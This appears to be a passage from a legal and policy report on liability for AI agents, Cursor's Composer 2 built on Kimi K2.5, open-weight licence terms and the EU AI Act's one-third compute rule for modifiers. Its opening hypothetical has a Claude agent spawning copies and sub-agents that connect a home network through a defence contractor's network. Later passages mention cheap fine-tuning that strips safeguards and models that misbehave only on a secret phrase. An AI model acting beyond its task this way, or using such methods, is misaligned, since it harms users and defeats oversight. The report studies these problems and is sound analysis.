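Both replies assume that someone can find out which AI acted and for whom. *How to Count AIs* opens with a story in which nobody can. In 2030 a user lets Claude improve a slow home internet connection. Claude makes seventeen copies of itself, consults a GPT-7 service and sends out small Qwen agents, which consult a network-mapping service. Three months later the FBI arrives, because the home network has been connecting through a defence contractor's network. The Qwen agents no longer exist, and nobody admits to running the copy of Claude that approved the connection.

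Arbel and colleagues distinguish two kinds of identity that the law needs in such a case. "Thin" identity ties each action to a human principal, so that a court can ask whether that person was at fault. "Thick" identity sorts AI systems into lasting units with coherent goals, so that the law can penalise the unit itself. They think thick identity is necessary because even careful owners can't prevent every harm. If a Wal-Mart employee goes on a murderous rampage, holding only Wal-Mart liable is a poor deterrent, since the employee knows the plan and can choose not to carry it out.

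The unit held accountable should be whatever group of AI systems shares the same goals, which need not be a model, a copy or a conversation. Arbel and colleagues imagine twins, Anna and Betty, whose misdeeds are always blamed on Anna. Punishing Anna has no effect on Betty if Betty doesn't care about her. If the twins are content whenever either one succeeds, the law must punish both.

Their solution is the "A-corp", a company that humans own and AI systems run. It could hold property, sign contracts and be sued, and every act on its behalf would need its digital certificate, which would link the act to a human owner. The AI systems in charge would need money and computing power to pursue their goals, so they would have a reason to share control only with systems that have the same goals. A-corps that chose badly would run out of resources, and the survivors would tend to behave as single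 agents and avoid liability because damages are expensive. In the dosing example, the patient could sue the A-corp without finding out which copy of which agent had picked the dataset.

The main objection is that an A-corp could become a liability shield. Mukherjee and Chang summarise the general worry about AI personhood that an AI may have no assets beyond what its creators provide. The dosing company could set up an A-corp with $50,000 and let it train the model, leaving the patient to seek $1 million from the A-corp.

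Arbel and colleagues would let courts hold owners responsible for harm they could reasonably have prevented, but negligence law already covers those cases. The A-corp is meant to help in the other cases, where the patient's compensation would depend entirely on the A-corp's assets. Compulsory insurance would partly remedy this. Idaho and Utah have already passed laws against AI personhood. The prediction that A-corps would organise themselves into coherent agents is so far only a theory.

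### Evidence of human fault in a chain of agents

Mukherjee and Chang want to keep liability with humans and give courts a better way to identify which humans should be liable. In their main example, a user asks an AI called CreatorBot for a report on market trends. CreatorBot designs and deploys several ScraperBots, which copy large amounts of copyrighted material. Nobody can sue the bots. The user gave a lawful and very general instruction, and the developer can argue that it made a general-purpose tool with many lawful uses.

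Under the proposed concept of "operational agency", a court would treat three features of an AI as evidence about the people who built and deployed it.

| Feature of the AI | What it is evidence of | Possible evidence against CreatorBot's developer |
|---|---|---|
| The goals it pursues | Intent | A reward for collecting data regardless of copyright |
| Its ability to predict outcomes | Foresight | Logs in which it rated the copying as legally risky |
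| Its safety design | Standard of care | No check on permissions before it creates another agent |

The court would then draw a graph showing how the people, companies and AI systems involved influenced one another, and use it to divide responsibility among developers, fine-tuners, deployers and users. In the dosing case, the court would focus on what the supplier built into the agent and what the company left unchecked. A jury would still have to turn the graph into percentages, but with better evidence. The method does not require creating a new kind of legal person, and it is compatible with AB 316 because defendants may still present evidence of one another's fault.

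Its weakness is that an AI's goals may differ from its developer's. Arbel and colleagues describe an AI's goals as the product of training data, rewards, prompts and accumulated memories that no human fully controls. If CreatorBot had learned to copy aggressively even though its developer never rewarded copying, its behaviour would suggest an intention that nobody had.

The evidence of foresight can mislead in a similar way. Mukherjee and Chang argue that a developer who trains a system on data describing a risk can't claim ignorance of it. But a large language model learns from much of the public internet, which describes almost every risk, so nearly all harm would count as foreseeable unless this principle were limited. Mukherjee and Chang leave the limits to the courts. Safety design is the most reliable of the three because it usually reflects choices that people made and can explain.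 Even so, if everyone in the chain chose carefully, the graph would lead back to people who had done nothing wrong.

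## A commercial model built on another company's open weights: Composer 2 and Kimi K2.5

A company that builds on another company's model can face claims under that model's licence, as well as claims for harm. In March 2026 the maker of Cursor, a program for writing code with AI, released Composer 2 without naming Kimi K2.5, the Chinese model it was built on. Kimi K2.5's licence requires large businesses to display the model's name.

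### How the base model came to light

Anysphere, a San Francisco company, makes Cursor, and most accounts call the company Cursor too. On 19 March it launched Composer 2, a programming model. eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot's Kimi Tech* (2026) notes that the announcement gave prices and test scores but did not name the model Cursor had started from. The announcement did refer to "a base model", so a careful reader could tell that Cursor had started from one.

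A developer known as Fynn identified Composer 2's base model within hours. VentureBeat reports that Fynn sent Cursor's traffic through a proxy, a program that can record messages on their way to a server. The requests specified a model called `accounts/anysphere/models/kimi-k2p5-rl-0317-s515-fast`. "Kimi-k2p5" is Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model that the Beijing company Moonshot AI had released in January. "Rl" is reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behavior that earned high scores. "0317" looks like March 17, two days before the launch.

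Cursor had blocked this kind of interception for its previous model, Composer 1.5, and Fynn thought the failure to block it for Composer 2 was an oversight. A neutral internal name would also have avoided revealing the base model.

Lee Robinson, a Cursor vice president, soon confirmed the finding. Aman Sanger, a co-founder, called it "a miss" not to have mentioned Kimi from the start. On 20 March Moonshot congratulated Cursor in a statement that Willison (2026) reproduces. Moonshot added that Cursor used K2.5 through Fireworks AI, a company that runs models for paying customers, "as part of an authorized commercial partnership".

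In April the US House Committee on Homeland Security and House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party (2026) wrote to Cursor with concerns about national security. They asked for, among other things, Cursor's internal discussions about whether and when to tell customers where the model came from. They also pointed out that American laboratories had accused Moonshot of training on their models' outputs. In the investigation's final report, the House Committee on Homeland Security (2026) warns that companies can adapt and rename a downloaded model and put it into other products without disclosing its origin.

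### A quarter of the compute

Robinson defended Composer 2 as largely Cursor's own work. In a post that Dataconomy quotes, he wrote that only about a quarter of the compute spent on the final model went into Moonshot's base model, and the rest went into Cursor's training.

The absolute numbers depend on what Robinson meant by "the base". K2.5 has 1.04 trillion weights and uses 32 billion of them for each token, a short piece of text. A common rule of thumb multiplies the weights in use by the number of training tokens and by six. Moonshot reported training Kimi K2 on 15.5 trillion tokens, then training K2.5 from it on about 15 trillion more. Together these give

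6 × 32 billion × 30.5 trillion ≈ 5.9 × 10²⁴ operations,

and Cursor's share would be about 1.8 × 10²⁵. If Robinson counted only the second stage, both figures fall by about half. He may also have counted the computing power that Composer 2 used to attempt practice tasks, which is a large part of reinforcement learning. An outsider can't check the fraction without knowing these things, although the EU's rules for companies that modify models depend on a similar comparison.

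The Cursor Research Team's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), which does name Kimi K2.5, describes the additional training. Cursor first trained K2.5 further on a large collection of data, mostly code. It then used reinforcement learning on programming tasks that imitated real Cursor sessions, updating all of the model's weights. The report also compares the two models' scores, in per cent:

| Test | Kimi K2.5, as Cursor measured it | Kimi K2.5, as Moonshot reported it | Composer 2 |
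|---|---|---|---|
| CursorBench | 36.0 | none | 61.3 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 65.1 | 73.0 | 73.7 |
| Terminal-Bench | 47.3 | 50.8 | 61.7 |

CursorBench is Cursor's private test, built from its own engineers' work. Composer 2 scores far higher than its base model on CursorBench and clearly higher on Terminal-Bench. On SWE-bench Multilingual, a public test of fixing software bugs, it scores less than one point above the figure Moonshot reported for K2.5. So three quarters of the compute made the model much better at the work Cursor cares about, but perhaps very little better at other work.

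The training also produced some unwanted habits, such as leaving long passages of reasoning in code comments. Cursor watched for these habits and sometimes added new rewards to correct them, so it had at least some control over them. If Composer 2 did something harmful, an investigator could make Hacker and Holweg's comparison with the unmodified model because K2.5's weights are public, but only after learning that K2.5 was the base.

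### What the Kimi licence requires

Moonshot's licence is mostly the standard MIT software licence. ScanCode LicenseDB's *Modified MIT License* reproduces the version for Kimi K2. It permits anyone, free of charge, to use, copy, modify, merge, publish, distribute, sublicense and sell the model, provided they include the copyright notice and the permission text in every copy or substantial portion. Moonshot gives no warranty and disclaims liability.

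Moonshot added one paragraph, which covers any company that uses the model "or any derivative works thereof" in a commercial product or service with more than 100 million monthly active users or more than $20 million in monthly revenue. The company must "prominently display" the name "Kimi K2" on the product's user interface. The K2.5 licence has the same paragraph with "Kimi K2.5" as the name.

The paragraph's thresholds apply to the whole product, so a company must display the name even if Kimi runs only one minor feature of a product that earns $25 million a month. The paragraph also covers "derivative works" with no exception for a company that adds a lot of training, so it doesn't matter here that three quarters of the compute was Cursor's. The name must be on the user interface, so a mention in a blog post or technical report is not enough.

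Below the thresholds, a company can often avoid disclosing its base model. The licence requires the copyright notice only in copies of the model, and a company that keeps its derivative on its own servers gives customers no copies. For a product like Cursor, only the added paragraph of the licence would require the company to tell users which model it built on.

### Whether Cursor complied

Cursor had more than one million daily users in April, far below 100 million a month. But the newsletter Natural 20 put its reported revenue at $2 billion a year, or about $167 million a month, which is more than eight times the revenue threshold. The figure is second-hand, but it would have to be more than eight times too high for Cursor to fall below the threshold.

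If Cursor was relying on the public licence, it should therefore have displayed "Kimi K2.5" in the product from the first day. VentureBeat suggests that it may not have done so originally. Robinson wrote that Cursor was following the licence. That could be true if Cursor had separate terms, since a developer can offer the same model to different customers on different terms. Moonshot referred to a commercial partnership, and may have agreed that Cursor could leave the name out. Moonshot also publicly congratulated Cursor, so it is unlikely to have considered Cursor in breach.

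The terms of the partnership do not appear to be public, so outsiders cannot tell whether they removed the display duty or whether they were in place before the launch. It is also unclear whether Moonshot had an agreement with Cursor or only with Fireworks. Fireworks could not have waived the duty on its own, because a licensee cannot pass on more rights than it has.

The distinction matters because Cursor modified the model. According to the *Composer 2 Technical Report*, Cursor's training system changed the weights and uploaded the changes after every step. Fireworks downloaded them and ran the updated model on more practice tasks. An agreement that covered only hosting by Fireworks might not have covered Cursor's modifications. The House committees demanded that Cursor hand over its communications with both companies about licensing by 13 May.

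Cursor's customers probably had no claim under the licence, because Cursor owed the duty of attribution to Moonshot, which could waive it. A customer that wanted to avoid Chinese models for security reasons had to rely on Cursor to disclose the model's origin voluntarily, or on a promise in its own contract with Cursor. An attribution clause informs the public only if the original developer insists on it, and the developer may have little reason to do so when the company using its model is a paying partner.

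Moonshot stopped calling its licence a modified MIT licence when it released Kimi K3 in July. Willison (2026) quotes a new clause for companies in the "Model as a Service" business. If such a company and its affiliates have had more than $20 million in total revenue over any 12 consecutive months, it needs a separate agreement with Moonshot before any commercial use of the model or its derivatives. Under the old licence, the threshold was $20 million in a single month, and a company that crossed it only had to display the model's name.

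The new clause should suit Moonshot better, since it can negotiate with a few hosting companies instead of monitoring every product that uses its models. Whether the clause would cover a coding tool depends on how the licence defines "Model as a Service". If it covered Cursor, the revenue of SpaceX, which bought Cursor in August, would presumably count as well.

Cursor may not need K3. It was already training models from scratch, according to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*. Constantin (2026), in *Cursor, Airbnb and DoorDash run Chinese AI models, House report finds*, reports that the company also plans to explore phasing out Chinese open-weight models because of "geopolitical risk", though it has not set a timetable.

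### How other licences treat descendants

If Cursor had started from a model under the plain MIT licence, such as DeepSeek's R1, it could have kept the base secret without breaching the licence. By contrast, Meta's licence for Llama 4 requires anyone who uses Llama to create or improve a model, and then makes that model available, to begin its name with "Llama" and display "Built with Llama" on a website, user interface, blog post, "about" page or product documentation. These duties apply to companies of any size. Companies that had more than 700 million monthly users when Meta released the model also need separate permission to use it.

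Developers may not fully comply with a license even when a model's origin is obvious. One of DeepSeek's small reasoning models, based on Llama 3.3, is called DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B. The name shows the model's origin more clearly than most names do, but Llama's license requires "Llama" to be at the beginning.

Google's terms for Gemma 3 focus on how people use the model, prohibiting uses such as generating malware. Anyone who passes on Gemma or a derivative must include the same prohibitions as an enforceable part of their own agreement with the recipient. Suppose a laboratory in Lyon fine-tunes Gemma and gives it to a hospital supplier, which modifies it again and sells it to a clinic. The laboratory must bind the supplier to the prohibitions, and the supplier must then do the same with the clinic. If the laboratory forgets, the supplier may not know the restrictions exist. Llama's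 licence also lists prohibited uses, and anyone who distributes the model must include a copy of the licence.

The licences differ most over distillation, where the student may contain none of the teacher's weights. Google's definition of "Model Derivatives" includes models trained on Gemma's outputs to perform similarly to Gemma. Meta's naming rule also covers models trained on Llama's "outputs or results". The Kimi K2.5 licence mentions only the software and its derivative works, so it probably doesn't cover a student that starts from other weights.

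| Licence | Must the maker of a derivative name the base? | Must use restrictions be passed on? | Does it cover models trained only on outputs? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain MIT | Only in the notice with each copy | No restrictions to pass on | No |
| Kimi K2.5 | On the user interface, above the thresholds | No restrictions to pass on | Probably not |
| Llama 4 | In the model's name and with "Built with Llama" | Yes, with a copy of the licence | Yes, for the naming rule |
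| Gemma 3 | In a notice with each copy | Yes, as an enforceable term | Yes, if the aim is similar performance |

### Whether weights attract copyright

All four licences assume that the developer has rights in the weights that it can license. American courts do not appear to have decided whether developers have such rights. Copyright protects original works by human authors, and effort alone does not make a work original. In *Feist v. Rural* (1991), the Supreme Court refused to protect an ordinary telephone directory because listing names alphabetically involved no creativity.

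Moonshot could argue that copyright protects the weights because they result from its engineers' creative choices about the data, the architecture and the rewards. It could also compare the weights to computer programs, which copyright protects, since both determine what a computer does. An opponent could reply that nobody chose any of the trillion numbers, because an optimisation procedure calculated them, and copyright does not protect procedures. The opponent's argument seems stronger for the numbers themselves, though a court might be reluctant to leave such expensive work unprotected.

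The answer determines how much power the licence has. If Moonshot has a copyright in the weights, anyone who copies or adapts them without permission infringes it, including people who have never dealt with Moonshot. Without a copyright, the licence is at most a contract. Trade secrecy can protect Composer 2's weights, which Cursor keeps to itself, but not the weights Moonshot has published.

Even if Moonshot holds a copyright, the display duty might be hard to enforce. In *Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008), a federal appeals court held that a person who ignores the conditions of an open-source licence can be liable for copyright infringement. The Kimi licence explicitly makes the copyright notice a condition of its permission. The display duty comes later, after the disclaimer of liability, and is worded as "you shall", so a court could read it as a promise rather than a condition. Moonshot would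 then have to sue for breach of contract and prove its losses from the missing name, which might be very small.

An AI's involvement weakens the claim to copyright further. In *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025), a federal appeals court in Washington held that a work needs a human author, and the US Copyright Office concluded the same year that prompts alone generally do not make someone the author of an AI's output. The best argument for protecting weights rests on the engineers' choices. If an operator only tells an agent to make a model better at programming, and the agent selects the data and writes the training code, a human has made hardly any of those choices. British law is more generous, at least on paper. Since 1988 it has protected some computer-generated works that have no human author and treated whoever made the necessary arrangements as the author, although the government has consulted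 on abolishing this rule.

The original developer's rights, if it has any, would survive an AI's modifications. If an agent fine-tunes K2.5 with LoRA, the operator might be unable to stop a competitor from copying the adapter. But the competitor would still need K2.5 to use the adapter, and Moonshot's licence would still apply to K2.5.

### People who never agreed

A contract generally binds only the people who agreed to it. Suppose a hobbyist downloads K2.5, fine-tunes it and uploads the result under the plain MIT licence, without the paragraph Moonshot added. A company that has never heard of Moonshot downloads this version and builds a product that earns $30 million a month. If Moonshot holds copyright in the weights, the company is infringing it, even in good faith, because the hobbyist could not give away rights that Moonshot had kept. If there is no copyright, Moonshot may have a claim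 against the hobbyist but probably has none against the company earning the revenue.

The same problem limits clauses about distillation. A developer who accepts Google's terms and then trains a student model on Gemma's outputs breaches those terms by ignoring the rules on derivatives, but someone who collects outputs that others have posted online may never have accepted them. A copyright in the weights would not help Google much either, because the student contains none of Gemma's weights.

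It is easier to prove that a user agreed to the licence for Llama 4 or Gemma 3 than for K2.5, because Hugging Face makes users accept the terms before downloading the first two but not K2.5. In *Specht v. Netscape* (2002), a federal appeals court refused to enforce terms against people who had downloaded free software without clear notice that the terms existed. Cursor would struggle to use this defence, because Robinson had publicly said that the company was following the licence.

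If an agent downloads the model, perhaps no person has seen the licence. Most American states, including California, have adopted a uniform law on electronic transactions under which software can form a contract for the person using it, even if nobody reviewed what the software did. An operator whose agent clicks "accept" on the Llama licence has therefore probably accepted it. For K2.5 there is nothing to click, so a court would have to decide whether the operator had notice of the terms because its agent could read the licence file.

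## When a modifier becomes the provider: the EU's one-third rule and American thresholds

A modifier's duties under a licence are owed to the original developer, while the EU AI Act creates duties to the public, which for AI models fall on the provider. A company that changes someone else's model therefore needs to know whether the change makes it the provider of a new one. The Act's preamble says that people may fine-tune models "into new models", but the Act doesn't specify when that happens.

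The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) generally treat a downstream modifier as the provider if the modification uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original model. The guidelines are not binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the AI Act authoritatively, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

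The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises model providers, has begun enforcing these rules. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers took effect. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

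### How the ratio works

The guidelines apply to general-purpose models, which can competently perform a wide range of tasks. As a rough guide, the Commission includes any model that took more than 10²³ FLOP to train and can generate language or turn text into images or video. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP is among the most advanced and poses "systemic risk", meaning risk of serious harm across the EU market or to society as a whole.

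Formally, a modifier becomes a provider if the change significantly alters the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The one-third figure is an "indicative criterion" for such a change:

compute used for the modification / compute used for the original model > 1/3.

By the usual rule of thumb, training compute is about 6 × P × D, where P is the number of weights and D is the number of training tokens. If the modifier trains all the weights, P cancels out, and the ratio of the modifier's compute to the original compute is about the number of new training tokens divided by the number of original ones. The Commission chose a relative threshold because training on the same data takes more compute for a large model than for a small one, and a fixed threshold would therefore treat modifiers of large models more strictly.

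Suppose a company fine-tunes a model on 10 million tokens, and the original developer trained it on 2 trillion. The ratio is

10,000,000 / 2,000,000,000,000 = 0.000005.

To reach one third, the company would need about 667 billion tokens, or nearly 67,000 times as much data.

The AI agents in *PostTrainBench*, with ten hours each on one H100 chip, were also far below the threshold. The guidelines offer a formula based on hardware, which multiplies the number of chips, the running time in seconds, the chip's peak speed and the share of that speed actually achieved. At the 50% utilisation that the Commission assumes in its examples, this gives

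1 × 36,000 × 989 trillion × 0.5 ≈ 1.8 × 10¹⁹ FLOP.

Qwen3-1.7B, one of the models the agents fine-tuned, took roughly 3.7 × 10²³ FLOP to train, so the ratio of fine-tuning compute to original training compute is about 0.00005. An agent would have to run the chip for nearly eight years to make its operator a provider under the indicative one-third criterion.

Composer 2, Cursor's coding model based on Kimi K2.5, exceeds the one-third threshold. If three quarters of the total compute was Cursor's, as the company said, Cursor used three times as much compute as went into the base model, which is nine times the threshold. Some of Cursor's compute may have gone into attempts at practice tasks, which might not count. But Cursor could leave out almost eight ninths of its compute and still exceed one third.

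Composer 2 may also have crossed the threshold for systemic risk. By the estimate in the previous section, Moonshot used about 5.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP for K2.5 and Cursor added about 1.8 × 10²⁵. A provider that starts from existing weights has to include the compute used to produce them, which brings the total to about 2.4 × 10²⁵. If Cursor's "quarter" referred only to the last stage of Moonshot's training, the ratio of Cursor's compute to Moonshot's falls to about 1.5 and the total to 1.5 × 10²⁵, but both still exceed their thresholds.

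Cursor could argue that Composer 2 is not a general-purpose model, since the Commission excludes models that are competent only at a narrow set of tasks. That argument would be hard to defend for a model that began as a general assistant, unless later training destroyed its other abilities. Cursor might do better to argue that Composer 2 is less capable than the most advanced models. The Act allows a provider to rebut the presumption of systemic risk on that ground, but the provider has to notify the Commission first.

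### What the new provider has to do

A modifier that becomes a provider has four main duties:

- to keep technical documentation for the authorities
- to give information to companies that build the model into their products
- to adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law
- to publish a summary of the training data.

A company outside the EU must also appoint a representative there. All four duties are limited to the modification. A company that trains an open-weight model on another trillion tokens has to summarise those tokens but can leave the summary of the original data to the original developer.

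The first two duties and the need for a representative do not apply if the new provider releases its model under a free and open-source licence, charges nothing for it and publishes the weights. This exemption does not cover models with systemic risk.

If the original model posed systemic risk, the Commission presumes that the modified model does too. A modifier that becomes the provider must then also notify the Commission within two weeks, test the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents, and protect the weights against theft. The guidelines do not limit these duties to the modification, and it is hard to see how they could. A company can document its own training data separately, but to check whether the model helps with cyberattacks, for example, it has to test the whole model.

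An AI agent cannot be the provider, because the Act reserves that role for people, companies and other bodies. A provider may have others develop its model, so an operator that lets an agent do all the training has the same role as one that hires a contractor to do it.

Schnurr (2026) explains in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* that a company that modifies a model only for its own staff normally has no provider duties, provided that the use is not essential to a service for others, does not affect people's rights, and does not involve a model with systemic risk. A company can easily break the first condition by accident, for example when its customer service team starts to rely on an internal model.

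### Control over the weights

The one-third rule applies only if someone other than the original provider made the change. It is hard to decide who made the change when a customer fine-tunes a closed model through an API. Suppose a law firm uploads 5,000 contracts to OpenAI's fine-tuning service. The firm chooses the data, but OpenAI runs the training and keeps the weights.

The Commission says in a footnote that control over the weights may be an important factor in such cases. OpenAI would then probably count as the modifier. Its training for the law firm would be part of the original model's life cycle, and OpenAI's existing duties would continue without anyone having to calculate ratios. This makes sense to the extent that only OpenAI can test the weights directly or delete them. But the law firm may know much better than OpenAI what is in the contracts, and it would have no duties as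 a model provider.

The footnote is less helpful when a third company hosts an open-weight model. If a customer has a cloud company fine-tune a Qwen model, neither is the original provider. The cloud company holds the weights, but the customer may be entitled to download or delete them. The customer also seems closer to the definition of someone who "has a model developed", especially if it sells the result under its own name.

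### Where a compute ratio fails

A small training run can change a model greatly, as *PostTrainBench* showed, and safety training can be even easier to undo. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi et al., 2023) reported that fine-tuning on ten harmful examples, for less than $0.20, broke the safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo.

The guidelines can formally cover such a case, because the test is whether the change is significant, and the compute ratio is only an indication. A company that stripped the safeguards from a powerful open-weight model would arguably have changed its systemic risk, however little compute it used. But the European Commission says in its published FAQ that modifiers become providers only in exceptional cases, "specifically when" they exceed the one-third threshold. A company that relied on this answer would have good reason not to expect a fine.

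The Commission justifies the one-third threshold by arguing that, above it, the original provider can't reasonably foresee how the systemic risk will change. This suggests that the original provider remains responsible below the threshold and should foresee the effects of smaller modifications, including cheap attempts to remove safeguards. The developer of a closed model can refuse to train it on harmful examples, but the developer of an open-weight model can't supervise or recall the copies, so it can only take the danger into account before release.

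Repeated changes are another difficulty. A company that adds 5% of the original compute every month passes one third in the seventh month, yet no single update comes close. The guidelines refer to "the modification" and contain no rule for adding up several. If different companies make the changes, it also matters what they compare them with. Suppose four companies modify a model in turn, and each uses 30% of the compute already in the model it received. The total grows by a factor of

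1.3 × 1.3 × 1.3 × 1.3 ≈ 2.86.

The added compute in the last model is then nearly twice the original compute, yet none of the four companies has added more than a third of what it started with. If each company had to compare its added compute with the first model's, the second would already exceed the threshold, at 39%. The guidelines' phrase "original model" could mean either the first model or the one each company started with. Agents make this problem more pressing because they can carry out many small rounds of training with little human time.

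Merging can produce an even odder result. Suppose a base model took 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, and two companies each use another 3.5 × 10²⁴ to train their own derivatives. A third company averages the two sets of weights and sells the result. Averaging a trillion weights takes only a few trillion operations, so the ratio is practically zero and the third company is not the provider under the indicative criterion. But the annex to the guidelines counts the compute behind merged weights towards the merged model's total, which is 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, above the threshold for systemic risk. The Commission would have to rely on the formal test to find someone responsible for the model.

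### When nobody knows the original compute

To calculate the ratio, a modifier needs to know how much compute the original developer used, but the Act does not guarantee that it will find out. According to the European Commission, the documentation for authorities includes the computing resources used for training, but the Commission's summary of the information for downstream companies doesn't mention them.

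For many open-weight models, the modifier can estimate the figure from the published numbers of weights and tokens. The Commission accepts estimates that are accurate to within 30%. If the modifier can't be expected to know the figure and can't estimate it, fixed thresholds apply:

| Original model | Threshold for the modification |
|---|---|
| With systemic risk | A third of 10²⁵, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
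| Any other general-purpose model | A third of 10²³, or about 3.3 × 10²² FLOP |

The thresholds that apply when the original model's compute is unknown are much stricter than the ordinary rule for most large models. Suppose a company runs 64 H100 chips for three weeks at 50% utilisation. This uses 5.7 × 10²² FLOP and costs about $97,000 at $3 an hour for each chip. If the company has no idea how much compute went into the original, and the model has no systemic risk, the company becomes a provider. If it learns that the original took as much compute as K2.5, its modification used about 1% of that amount, far below the one-third threshold.

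The fallback therefore usefully gives modifiers a reason to ask questions. It also makes a company's duties depend on what another company chooses to publish. A developer that keeps its figures secret increases the burden on its customers but faces no consequence itself, except perhaps lost business.

### Distillation and synthetic data

A developer that trains a distilled student from random weights has made a new model, so the one-third rule does not apply. The developer is the provider if the finished student is a general-purpose model. A student trained with less than 10²³ FLOP will usually fall outside the rules, even if its teacher has systemic risk, unless the student is unusually capable for its size.

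If the student starts from existing weights, the comparison is with the model that supplied them. For DeepSeek's small Qwen-based models, that is Qwen, not R1. DeepSeek trained them on about 800,000 examples. If these averaged 5,000 tokens, one pass is 4 billion tokens, compared with the 18 trillion on which Alibaba trained Qwen2.5. The ratio is about 0.0002, far below one third, even though DeepSeek meant to give the models a new ability to reason.

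The annex explicitly excludes the compute used to train a teacher. Compute used to generate the teacher's answers is a different matter, and the treatment depends on the kind of model:

- For a model without systemic risk, only compute that directly contributes to changing the weights counts. Writing training examples would seem not to qualify.
- For a model with systemic risk, or to decide whether a model belongs in that class, the provider has to count the compute used to generate synthetic data that is not publicly accessible. This includes discarded examples. If an AI writes 100 answers and the developer keeps the best ten, all 100 count.

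The difference can be very large. Generating a token takes about two operations per weight, and training on one takes about six. Suppose a teacher that uses 32 billion weights writes ten answers for each one kept, and the student has 3.2 billion weights. For every token that the student learns from, the teacher uses

10 × 2 × 32 billion = 640 billion operations,

while the training takes

6 × 3.2 billion ≈ 19 billion.

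Generation therefore takes about 33 times as much compute as training. A modification with a ratio of 0.02 when only training counts would have one of nearly 0.7 when generation counts too. If the company got the answers through another developer's API, it may not know the teacher model's size and would have to guess.

Publicly accessible synthetic data doesn't count, because the Commission thinks it may be impossible to tell apart from other public data. A company could presumably reduce its total by publishing the examples it has generated. That would be a loophole, but it would also let outsiders inspect the data.

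Another exclusion fits AI-directed training badly. Developers may leave out compute that improves a model "only through lessons learnt by humans", such as exploratory research and failed experiments. If an agent runs a hundred experiments overnight and uses the results to choose the next change, no human has learned from them. Read literally, the exclusion would not cover those experiments, so they would fall under the general rule, which counts all compute that contributed to the model's abilities. The Commission probably didn't have such agents in mind in July 2025.

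As far as its publications show, the European Commission has not revised the guidelines since July 2025, and it was still offering that edition for download in August 2026. It has said that it will review the guidelines in light of experience and that the approach to modifiers may change. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the AI Office gave the Act's advisory forum an overview of technological developments on 16 November, including the automation of AI research and development.

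### Measuring behaviour instead

The Commission calls compute an "imperfect proxy" for generality and capabilities, and says it may use benchmarks in future. Its research service, the Joint Research Centre, has proposed judging whether a modified model is new by how much its behaviour has changed.

A simple version of such a measure would give both models the same 1,000 questions and compare their answers one by one. Suppose each model gets 700 right. Their average scores are the same, but the modified model may fail 150 questions that the original got right and pass 150 that it got wrong, so their results would differ on 30% of the questions. Since a model can answer the same question differently on different days, the tester should run the original twice and allow for the differences between those runs.

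A measure of this kind could detect a small training run that removes safeguards, which a compute ratio would miss, and could show that a large run had little effect. But the result depends on the test questions. A general test would show almost no change in a model that has learned to give the wrong dose of one drug, or in one that misbehaves only when it sees a secret phrase. The modifier also can't run the test until it has trained the model, whereas it can estimate compute in advance and know what its duties will be.

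Hacker and Holweg propose a test that combines a compute threshold with "consequence scanning", a structured review of whether the modification introduces or amplifies risks. In the GPT-3.5 Turbo case, the compute ratio would be tiny, but a competent reviewer would notice that the training examples were harmful.

The hybrid test seems better than the one-third rule alone, because the size of a training run is often unrelated to how dangerous the resulting model is. But the hybrid test is less certain in its results. A company that checks carefully might find a risk and take on a provider's duties, while a careless competitor could avoid those duties by checking less and finding nothing. Regulators could reduce this problem by naming a few changes that always require a full review, such as training that weakens a model's refusal to help with weapons. Most companies that fine-tune a model on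 repair manuals or contracts could then still rely on the compute threshold.

### High-risk systems and Article 25

A company whose modification falls far below the one-third threshold can still become the provider of a high-risk AI system under Article 25 of the Act. High-risk systems include those used to select job applicants or as safety components in medical devices. A company takes over the provider's duties if it puts its own name on a high-risk system already on the market, makes a substantial modification to one, or changes the intended purpose of another system in a way that makes it high-risk.

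Changing a system's purpose may require no training. Schnurr gives the example of a company that licenses a general chatbot and connects it to a recruiting tool. The tool sends the chatbot a job description and a batch of CVs and prompts it for a ranked shortlist. The weights stay the same, so the modification compute is zero, but the company is now the provider of a high-risk system. It must manage risks, keep documentation, arrange human oversight and assess whether the system conforms to the law.

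A substantial modification is a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial conformity assessment, the formal check that a high-risk system meets the Act's requirements. The change must also affect compliance with those requirements or alter the purpose the provider assessed. In another of Schnurr's examples, a retailer buys a system that ranks applicants for entry-level jobs. Its personnel department later uses the system to assess existing employees for promotion, adds attendance records, and has it analyse videos of the candidates. These changes probably amount to a substantial modification, which would make the retailer the provider.

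Smaller changes are harder to classify. The retailer might retrain the system every year on recent applications, which could slightly change its accuracy for different groups, or the vendor might replace the underlying language model with a newer one. The classification depends largely on how broadly the vendor wrote the initial assessment. If the vendor planned for retraining in that assessment, the retailer can retrain without becoming a provider. A vendor can therefore influence, years in advance, which company will have to repeat the assessment.

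Schnurr suggests that authorities could require a periodic check of whether a series of minor updates has added up to a substantial change. This check would also suit the one-third rule. The paper generally favours leaving routine updates alone, and it comes from CERRE, a research centre whose corporate members Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft supported the project. Schnurr acknowledges that the check would nevertheless add to companies' duties.

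Article 25 also assumes that somebody decides what a system is for. An agent with access to a company's files might start comparing job candidates as one step in a broader task, even though nobody deployed it for recruitment. Schnurr thinks the rule on changed purposes is poorly suited to such cases and leaves open whether the agent's supplier or the company using it should be responsible. The draft guidelines on high-risk systems partly answer this. According to Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), they treat a provider as intending high-risk uses if it presents its system as broadly applicable and does not exclude those uses.

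When a modifier becomes the provider under Article 25, the original provider must normally supply the information and technical access the modifier needs. The original provider can avoid this duty by clearly stating that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. Schnurr notes that the Act does not appear to require the modifier to tell the original provider about the change. The original provider may therefore not know that it owes assistance until the modifier asks.

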